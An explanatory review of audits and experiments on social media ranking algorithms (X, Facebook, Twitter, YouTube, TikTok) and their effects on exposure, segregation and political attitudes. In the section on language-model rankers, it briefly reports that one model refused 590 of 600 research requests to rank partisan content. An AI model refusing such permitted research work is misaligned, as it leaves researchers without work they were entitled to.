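A language model then scored each post for how strongly it expressed each of the 19 values. The team had trained the model on human judgements and designed it to account for disagreement among readers about what a post expresses. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each value changed the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the For You feed. Posts expressing conservation values were more likely to reach it (a coefficient of 0.133), and those expressing openness to change were slightly more likely to (0.034). Posts expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) or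 self-transcendence (−0.054) were less likely to.

Finally, the researchers compared the order in which each person ranked the values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's places in the two orders. Suppose, with only four values, that a woman ranks caring first, then independence, tradition and achievement, and that the algorithm favours tradition most, then independence, achievement and caring. The differences are 3, 0, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

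Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to favour ones that did not match people's values, with an average correlation of −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). The average was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans.

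Epstein and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan. The figure for Democrats was again clearly negative (−0.199), but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.037). The difference between the parties therefore seems reliable, while the evidence on Republicans alone is consistent with anything from slight misalignment to slight alignment.

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes the algorithm's selection, not the finished feed. Because X was picking from accounts that suited the user, the posts it picked could still match the user's values overall, though less well than the Following feed did. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI was headlined "Your 'For You' algorithm disagrees with you", which is a strong reading of this result. Users themselves saw the algorithm as slightly aligned with them, with perceived alignment averaging 0.162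 among Republicans and 0.031 among Democrats.

### Do people reply to what clashes with their values?

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X in the 24 hours after installing the extension. The table gives the average correlation between participants' own values and the values expressed in the posts they acted on.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
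|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but their replies followed a different pattern. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. For example, a Democrat replies angrily to a post that offends her values, and the system learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them.

Replies made up only 6.8% of people's actions, so the loop depends on how heavily X weighted them. At the weights published in 2023, replies would have carried about two-thirds of the total weight if all the other actions were likes, and about half if they were all reposts. Either share is enough to pull the feed away from what people liked. At the lower reply weight of August 2026, the share would be between 27% and 42%. X did not publish the weights it was using in autumn 2024.

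There is much less evidence for this step than for the mismatch itself. The analysis of individual behaviour covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the result depends on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the study found the opposite for likes and reposts.

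The gap between the parties could have other explanations. Posts expressing values that Republicans hold were more common among high-engagement posts on X overall, so Democrats may have come across more to argue with. Or the algorithm may have promoted much the same values to everyone. If those were values such as tradition and rule-following, it would match Democrats less well even if it learned nothing from their replies. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause could be the supply of right-wing content or a psychological difference between partisans, and declined to speculate further. In the paper, Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data.

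Bier's statement about the reply predictor and ragebait fits the proposed loop, but it does not explain why the loop would affect Democrats more.

An obvious remedy is to let people choose the values used to rank their feed, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). Epstein warned in the same interview that this could produce "value echo chambers", in which people see only what fits their existing values. This resembles the problem Milli and colleagues found with stated preferences, since a feed that faithfully reflects people's values will also reflect their wish to avoid some of their fellow citizens.

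### Which kind of feed people say they prefer

Surveys have also measured whether people want a ranked feed at all. In a 2026 poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest social media users, more preferred an algorithmic feed (44%) than a chronological one (38%).

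Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets the poll as a sign that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. But people who already enjoy ranked feeds may instead use social media more. Age may also explain some of the pattern, since Sky TG24 notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age.

When platforms compare feeds by total minutes or clicks, the people who use the app most have the most influence on the result. They are also the most inclined to favour the algorithm, so a ranked feed can score higher even when most people would prefer something else.

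An earlier poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* (2023), asked 1,000 American citizens about their ideal platform. Of these, 53% chose chronological order, 22% an algorithm and 8% a selection by editors or an appointed user, while 17% were unsure. Chronological order had a smaller lead in 2026, though differences in the polls' wording could explain part of the change.

Wording clearly affected the answers in the 2023 poll. Only 48% of respondents thought it would be good for a platform to display posts using an algorithm based on interests, behaviour, popularity and engagement, while 66% approved of "personalized recommendations" based on interests and behaviour as a way to discover content. The two questions are about different features, but the underlying technology is much the same.

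The preference for chronological order also seems inconsistent with the first audit, in which people judging tweets one at a time slightly preferred the ranked selection. Both answers may be sincere, since someone can want most of the posts an algorithm picks and still object to not knowing why it picked them. When people recall a feed, the unwanted political posts may also count for more than they do in an average over ten tweets.

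### Samples, labels and baselines

Both audits relied on people willing to let researchers record their feeds. In the 2023 sample, 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey. Quotas made the 2024 sample more balanced, but they can't correct for differences between people who are willing to install a tracking extension and people who aren't. The extensions also worked only in a desktop browser. People who mostly use X on their phones may behave differently there, and feeds based on that behaviour may differ too.

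Milli and colleagues checked their readers' judgements against GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings gave similar results for hostility and partisanship, and a larger rise in anger among political tweets (1.47 SD, compared with 0.75 by readers' ratings). GPT-4 was given only text, so it missed anything conveyed by a picture or a linked article, while readers saw everything but their own politics influenced their judgements. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the findings more credible.

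The value audit depends more on its classifier, because nobody could label 19 values by hand in every post. Random errors would mostly make real effects harder to detect, but a systematic error could produce a false one. For instance, the classifier might reasonably label an angry post about lawbreakers as expressing the value of following rules. Some of the feed's apparent tendency to promote conservation values could then come from its known tendency to promote angry posts.

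The choice of baseline affects the results at least as much. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it is full of news agencies. In the 2023 audit, Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones. News agency headlines are usually calm, so their removal probably explains some of the measured rise in anger. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where they made up roughly 8% of all tweets. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter was deliberately boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the audit measured the effects of that boost together with those of ranking by engagement.

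The two audits also used the baseline differently. Milli and colleagues compared complete feeds, and Twitter's ranked feed drew more of its tweets from accounts the user did not follow, so their figures combine the effect of reordering posts from followed accounts with the effect of adding posts from strangers. Epstein and colleagues measured selection only among posts from followed accounts. This isolates the effect of reordering but leaves out strangers' posts, which may be the main source of provocation for some users.

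The algorithm influences even the list of accounts a user follows, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia (2026), those who received the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later switched to the chronological feed, those activists' posts would appear there too, so an audit that treated that feed as a record of free choice would understate the algorithm's effect.

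Audits can establish what a system amplified and for whom at the time of the study, but not whether it had a lasting effect on anyone. The −0.17 SD for feelings about opponents is based on reactions to single tweets, recorded immediately after reading. Even in the ranked feed, people said that 59% of political tweets did not change their view of the other side. Any changes in feeling might fade within minutes or build up over years, and researchers can find out which only by changing people's feeds and following them over time.

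## Measurements of who sees what on deployed platforms

Two claims about recommender systems have been common in public debate since the early 2010s. The American activist Eli Pariser argued in a 2011 book that personalised feeds and search results hide views their users disagree with, an effect he called the "filter bubble". The "rabbit hole" claim is that recommendations, especially on YouTube, lead viewers step by step towards extreme material. Both claims are about what users are shown, which researchers can record.

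### An index of segregation

The usual measure of ideological segregation comes from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. For each news outlet, they calculate what share of its liberal and conservative visitors are conservative. They then average this share over the outlets that conservatives visit, do the same for liberals, and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each visit one outlet. Outlet A attracts 80 of the conservatives and 20 of the liberals, and everyone else goes to outlet B, so A's audience is 80% conservative and B's is 20%. The average conservative visits an outlet whose audience is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68% conservative, and the average liberal visits one whose audience is 32% conservative. The index is the difference between the two, 36 points. It would be 0 if both groups used the same outlets in the same proportions,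 and 100 if they had no outlets in common.

Benton, a communications policy institute, summarises Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures for online news in 2009. The news sites conservatives visited had audiences that were 60.6% conservative on average, compared with 53.1% for the sites liberals visited. The difference, called the isolation index, was only 7.5 points.

The index depends on what counts as an outlet. If all 200 people use the same video site, but the conservatives all watch one video there and the liberals all watch another, the index is 0 for sites and 100 for videos. According to *Curation Bubbles*, nearly all research on partisan audiences has counted by source, which amounts to assuming that all stories from the same newspaper or website have the same audience.

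### Facebook during the 2020 election

The largest study of this kind is *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta to analyse aggregated data on 208 million American users. The study covered links to political news that people had shared more than 100 times between September 2020 and the start of February 2021, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*.

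For each link, the researchers compared three audiences. The potential audience was everyone who could have seen the link because a friend, page or group had posted it. The exposed audience was everyone whose feed showed it, and the engaged audience was everyone who reacted, commented or shared. Ranking causes any change between the first and second audiences, while a change between the second and third mostly reflects users' own choices.

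González-Bailón and colleagues report that segregation was high and rose at both steps. Conservatives had a substantial set of news sources that almost nobody else read, with no liberal equivalent, and 97% of the links that Facebook's outside fact-checkers rated false had mainly conservative audiences. The fact-checkers chose which links to check, so this figure may not hold for all false news on the site. Pages and groups were much more segregated than friends. David Lazer's explanation is that people keep friends they disagree with but have no similar reason to follow pages they disagree with.

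Solomon Messing, who had worked at Facebook and co-written an earlier study of the same question, disputed the finding about ranking in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Ranking raised segregation when the researchers classified links by website, but when they classified each story separately, segregation was far higher to begin with and about the same before and after ranking. In a longer critique, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggests a possible explanation. A site such as YouTube looks moderate because its left-wing and right-wing audiences cancel out. If Facebook's ranking shows fewer YouTube links, feeds will look more segregated when links are classified by website, even though the stories in them are no more partisan than before.

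In their published reply, Sandra González-Bailón and Lazer point out that the overall figure averages over important differences. Ranking increased segregation in posts from users and pages and among people with a strong interest in politics, but greatly reduced it in posts from groups. Even when segregation was measured by story, ranking enlarged the homogeneous audience on the right. Messing accepts some of these differences but considers them small. Messing's objection to the headline claim seems right, since story-level data are the better measure and show no general increase. But the average of zero combines opposite effects, so it doesn't show that ranking had no effect.

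The two sides also disagree about how to interpret an experiment that switched off Facebook's ranking, which the next section covers. Messing also noticed that ranking moved both liberals and conservatives towards more liberal content, perhaps because Facebook demoted posts that were false or close to breaking its rules, more of which came from the right. If so, part of what the index counts as segregation among liberals would result from a policy that favours accuracy.

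It is harder to say how much of the segregation comes from users' choices. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) notes that the earlier study by Messing and co-authors, and another of Google Search, gave individual choice the larger role. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues found that differences in what Facebook shows people can account for most of the polarisation in the news they consume there. These results are partly compatible because users choose both whom to follow and what to click, and differences in exposure include the effects of whom they follow. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, so an algorithm helps shape the "potential" audience before ranking begins. Comparing the three audiences cannot separate the influence of these recommendations from users' own tastes.

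### Which parties Twitter amplified in 2020

Segregation measures treat left and right alike. A separate concern is that ranking gives some parties more reach than others. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a team working at or for Twitter, measured this for April to August 2020, two years before Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it had left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. The researchers compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of other users:

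amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the tweets ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

If 3% of the ranked group and 2% of the chronological group saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification is 50%.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%.

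Yet individual politicians of the right had no significant advantage over those of the left. Overlapping audiences explain this. Suppose each of two parties has two politicians, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 10 users to 20. In the chronological feed, all four reach different people, so each party reaches 20. If the first party's politicians also reach different people in the ranked feed, their party reaches 40, an amplification of 100%. If 10 users see both of the second party's politicians, that party reaches only 30, an amplification of 50%. A party can therefore gain more from ranking because its members' audiences overlap less, even when ranking amplifies every politician equally.

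Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country, which is evidence against the simple claim that engagement-based ranking favours extremes. The results for American news were less clear. By one set of media ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. By a second set, ranking amplified the partisan left relatively little, at 10.5%. The other groups differed little from one another, though neutral outlets got significantly less amplification than the rest.

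Huszár and colleagues caution that their estimates of algorithmic amplification are probably too low. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had found in the ranked feed and shared, which narrows the difference between the groups. The study does not determine what causes the amplification.

A smaller study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, examined whether ranking favoured like-minded accounts among those people already followed. For 51 far-left participants, ranking raised the reach of far-left accounts by 22% (95% interval 5% to 43%). This is compatible with the 2023 audit, in which ranking showed left-leaning users more tweets from the right, because that audit also counted tweets from accounts users didn't follow. Ranking may have favoured like-minded accounts among those people followed while also adding tweets from opponents they didn't follow.

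### Why studies of YouTube disagree

In 2023 Muhammad Haroon and colleagues published an audit of YouTube using "sock puppets", automated accounts they trained on partisan videos. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics. As the accounts followed its recommendations, a small but growing share of the recommended videos came from conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, particularly for accounts on the far right.

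In the same year, Annie Chen and colleagues reported what real people had watched. The audience for extremist channels was mainly a small group of people who already held strong racial or gender resentments. They usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other websites, and non-subscribers rarely received recommendations for these channels.

An automated account watches videos its programmers chose and then follows recommendations by a fixed rule. This is a good way to find out what YouTube would recommend to someone with a particular viewing history, but it doesn't show how many people have that history or how they would respond to the recommendations. Suppose 2% of the recommendations to a far-right account come from extremist channels. A bot that picks recommendations at random will watch those channels 2% of the time. A real viewer who finds them repellent will never watch them,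 while a subscriber may watch little else, whatever YouTube recommends.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024 with "counterfactual bots". They started with Americans' YouTube viewing, which the research company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers cleared an automated account's history and had it replay one person's videos in their original order, so that YouTube responded to a real record. Some bots then kept copying the person, while others switched to following recommendations by rule. The researchers used the difference between the two groups to estimate how much the person's own choices added.

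For people with extreme tastes, following YouTube's recommendations led to more moderate videos than those they had chosen for themselves. This is strong evidence against a rabbit hole for people who already watch a lot of partisan material, but the test is easy to pass, because nearly any general recommender would show a more moderate mix to someone who watches almost nothing but extreme videos. The design also takes each person's taste as given, though earlier recommendations may have helped form it. The viewing dates from after YouTube's 2019 decision to recommend fewer borderline videos, so the result doesn't rule out rabbit holes before then.

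In 2022, Megan Brown and colleagues studied the recommendations that real YouTube users received and similarly found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing. Researchers still dispute which way YouTube's recommendations lean overall. Brown and colleagues found a slight pull to the right, while a team at New York University Abu Dhabi found a skew to the left.

More recent audits try to make bots less passive. In 2025 Hussam Habib and Rishab Nithyanand gave their bots emotional preferences and reported that YouTube's recommendations reinforced negative emotions.

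### Audits around the elections of 2024 and 2025

The team in Abu Dhabi next studied TikTok, where the main feed plays one video after another and users have much less choice. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia on up to 400 videos from one party's channels. For the next six days, each account watched whatever TikTok showed it. Between April and November 2024, the team attempted 567 runs, of which 323 were usable.

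TikTok accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and much of it was attacks. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, reports that anti-Democratic material made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican material made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

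To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have shown if it had ranked videos by likes, comments, followers and similar counts. None produced so large a skew. TikTok also has information that outsiders lack, such as how long each person watches, which could explain the skew. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), calculates that the gap between the parties on any such hidden measure would have to be 98 times the gap in likes. That makes a hidden cause less plausible, though likes are an odd point of comparison for viewing time.

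It is harder to dismiss a difference in the training videos, which came more often from independent creators on the Republican channels and from officeholders on the Democratic ones. TikTok's algorithm may have responded partly to the style of the videos, and it may have had more trouble finding similar videos for accounts trained on politicians' clips. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and do not claim that TikTok intended the skew. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those recommended.

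The same experiment offers some evidence against rabbit holes, in which a feed shows a user more and more of one kind of content. Political videos rose sharply after training, then declined as the accounts kept watching, although they stayed well above the level for untrained accounts. But these accounts watched everything they were shown for a week, while a person who skips cooking videos and finishes political ones gives TikTok a much stronger signal of interest in politics.

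Training accounts too weakly can also mislead researchers into concluding that a platform does not personalise politically. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations barely adapted to their politics.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) reports a similar audit of X, conducted before the February vote. It used automated accounts that followed 64 users spread almost evenly across eight parties. Only a fifth of the posts in their For You feeds came from accounts they followed. Among 436 German politicians, those of the far-right AfD appeared most. Politicians of the governing Social Democrats appeared 12 times less often than expected from their share of posts.

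In 2020, Huszár and colleagues had found that ranking amplified the AfD less than Germany's moderate parties. The change of ownership may not explain the reversal, because the two studies use different baselines. Huszár and colleagues compared reach in two kinds of feed among real users. The 2025 audit compared how often each party appeared with how many posts it made, so a party whose posts attract many replies will look amplified under any engagement-based ranking, even if nobody has changed it. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) coded videos for features such as hostility towards opponents and concluded that divisive ones had the advantage.

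### Rankers built on language models

Platforms have begun to let language models choose posts directly. *Polarization by Default* (2026) cites Bluesky's Jay Graber, who says that users can describe what they want to see and have a feed built for them. Because such a model reads the content, it can infer a user's politics from the wording of the videos the user watches.

Ghasemian and colleagues took the viewing histories and recommendations from the counterfactual-bot study and had three language models reorder YouTube's 30 suggestions. In one prompt, they asked only for a good match with the user's recent viewing. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and viewpoints and for less conspiratorial or extreme content. For comparison, they ranked the same videos by how similar their text was to what the user had watched.

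The table gives results for right-leaning histories, which made up most of the data. Each figure is the probability that a video of the named kind ranks above one that isn't, so random ordering would give 0.5. Ranges cover the three models.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Text similarity | Language model, match only | Language model, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a topic the user had been watching | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
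| From the user's political side | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.13–0.24 lower than match only |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

YouTube's own order did not favour the user's side. YouTube had also picked the 30 candidates, however, and this test cannot show whether that selection was tilted. Asking a language model for a closer match produced the narrowing that critics had long attributed to YouTube, even though the prompt did not mention politics. On two of the three models, it also moved extreme videos up the list. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also refused 590 of 600 requests when a prompt explicitly asked for partisan content.

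In a test with artificial user histories, the models could recommend either videos on the same topic from the opposing side or videos on other topics from the user's side. For abortion and immigration, they favored videos on the same topic. For elections, where the topic is less distinct, they leaned towards videos from the user's side.

With the added constraints, extreme videos ranked lower than in YouTube's order and topics still matched slightly better, though the variety of viewpoints only returned to about YouTube's level. A sentence in the prompt acted as a weight, but its wording doesn't show how much of one value is traded for another. The same wording lowered the figure for extreme videos to 0.43 on one model and 0.24 on another. The labels are also rough, since human judges agreed only 62% of the time when the classifier labeled a video extreme or conspiratorial.

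### What averages hide

Story-level data from Facebook, YouTube's ordering of its suggestions and the 2023 audit of Twitter are all evidence against the strong version of the filter bubble, in which ranking removes the other side from most people's feeds. People on Facebook do read very different political news, but much of the difference is already present in the friends, pages and groups they follow. The evidence is even weaker for the rabbit hole as a description of the typical viewer. A small audience does seek out extreme material, and a platform can recommend it to them without having created their interest in it.

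An average describes such an audience poorly. Suppose 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals read news, and 900 on each side use one shared outlet. The other 100 on each side use an outlet that nobody from the other side visits. The average conservative's outlet has a 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55% conservative audience and the average liberal's has 45%, so the index, which is the difference, is 10 points. Now suppose everyone uses one of two mildly partisan outlets, each drawing about 66% of one side and 34% of the other. The index is again about 10 points, although nobody is isolated. Either pattern could in principle have produced the 7.5 points that Gentzkow and Shapiro measured for 2009, but they found that readers with very one-sided news diets were rare.

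To study the isolated tenth, researchers have to report the whole distribution, or at least the top few per cent, and they need enough data to do so. If half of one per cent of users see mostly extreme content, a sample of 1,000 people will include about five of them, too few to analyse. Among the 208 million Americans in the Facebook data, the same fraction would be about a million people.

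## Experiments that switch a platform's own algorithm on or off

Researchers can test how a feed affects its readers by changing it for a random group of people and later surveying both that group and people whose feeds stayed the same. Academics working with Meta ran such experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and a team independent of X ran one on that platform in 2023.

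### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

The 2020 project paired 17 academics with researchers at Meta. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a research question or design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. Users who accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds answered up to five surveys. The changes to their feeds ran from 24 September, six weeks before the election, to 23 December, seven weeks after it.

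*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed in samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) removed reshared posts from the feeds of some of its roughly 23,000 Facebook users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for about half of its 23,377 Facebook users. A source counted as like-minded if Facebook's classifier put it on the user's side of politics, and the study moved down all of that source's posts, including those unrelated to politics.

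The table compares these three feeds with Facebook's ordinary one. The figures for the first two come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

| | Ordinary feed | Chronological | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
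| Time on Facebook | – | Much less | About 5% less | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation | – | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The chronological feed reduced engagement the most. People spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, shared and commented less. They spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

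This experiment also comes up in the dispute over whether Facebook's ranking segregates people. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing points out that ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources among political posts, compared with a chronological feed. Across all posts, ranking increased that exposure, as the table shows. Both can be true because political posts are a small part of the feed. Messing's figure is more relevant to political news.

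Removing reshared posts greatly reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. People without reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook than people with the ordinary feed (64% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). Polarisation didn't change either, but people in the sample who saw no reshares knew less about recent news. The estimate of this effect for Facebook users in general is less certain. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares inform people. A platform that removed them to fight falsehoods could leave its users knowing less.

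Nyhan and colleagues made by far the largest change in whose posts people saw. On a typical day, people in the altered group saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the ordinary group. The share from sources in neither camp rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, a larger increase than for political opponents. People also became more likely to interact with a like-minded post when they saw one, so their own tastes partly offset the demotion of those posts.

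The researchers then measured eight sets of attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven moved by 0.03 SD or less. The eighth, how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD. Critics of echo chambers would expect a fall, but the rise was not statistically significant. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or people who had previously seen a lot of political content, was significant either.

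Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, people also get political information from television and friends, and minds are hard to change during a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers also chose only to reduce like-minded content, not to increase it. They acknowledge that adding such content might polarise people even if removing it does not depolarise them.

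*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, tested the effect of showing people about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Attitudes again did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

These null results are precise, but they don't rule out effects that matter. The three experiments of 2023 put the effect on affective polarisation within roughly 0.03 SD of zero. Levi Boxell and colleagues found in 2022 that affective polarisation in the United States had grown by about 1.1 SD since 1978, or about 0.026 SD a year. An effect just too small for the experiments to detect could equal a year's growth. Feeds would then be a major cause if such effects added up year after year, but a minor one if they faded or happened only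 once, and a three-month experiment can't distinguish these cases.

### An "ordinary" feed that changed during the study

The comparison feed was unusual for part of the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Because Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, readers could have concluded that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured the effect of temporary measures.

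Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links from more than a thousand outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the reported gap.

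A rough calculation suggests that under normal ranking, the ranked feed would have had 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less, which is still a substantial gap. If the level in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed averaged 59 over the 91 days of the experiment, 51 of which fell on or after election day. If the level in the ranked feed dropped by 24% on election day and stayed there, it must have been about 68 before that. The calculation is only indicative, because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and the timing of most of the 63 changes is not public. A surge in election falsehoods could also have hidden some of the changes' effect, in which case the normal gap would be smaller still.

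The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues argue that this caveat is not enough, because the system changed while the study was running. They note that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, although researchers register their study plans in advance. A company that knew about a study could improve its feed while the study ran.

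The criticism is weaker when applied to the null result on polarisation. The chronological feed was compared with an unusually clean ranked feed, and might have looked better against Facebook's normal one. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed a much larger share of untrustworthy content and found no effect on attitudes, so Meta's smaller clean-up is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, at least one caused by that kind of content.

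A broader dispute is over Meta's role in the research. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking" but judged that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that such projects let companies control how researchers coded their variables, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers.

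That objection applies to Nyhan and colleagues, who used Facebook's classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. If the classifier mislabelled a liberal as a conservative, her feed would have lost posts from conservatives instead of liberals. Such errors would weaken the experiment and could contribute to a null result. However, the chronological feed didn't depend on a classifier, and it had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

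### Switching X's algorithm on and off in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation or internal data. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked For You feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological Following feed. The researchers then paid everyone to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. This created two experiments, one switching the algorithm on for some Following users and the other switching it off for some For You users. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85% of them said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

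| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
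| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction on all three political questions. The shift was 4.7 percentage points on priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 on the criminal investigations into Trump, and 7.4 on Zelensky. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current news, it was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Using a combined index reduces the risk of singling out a question that moved by chance.

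Switching the algorithm off did not detectably change these opinions. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead, it rose by about 0.02 SD, well within the range expected by chance, in a sample three times as large as the one for switching on. The evidence for an asymmetry is therefore stronger than one result being statistically significant and the other not. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with.

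In an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls the effects small by the usual conventions but adds that they appeared after only seven weeks, while many people have used ranked feeds for years. The size of the effects is also uncertain. The interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true shift could be close to nothing or twice the estimate.

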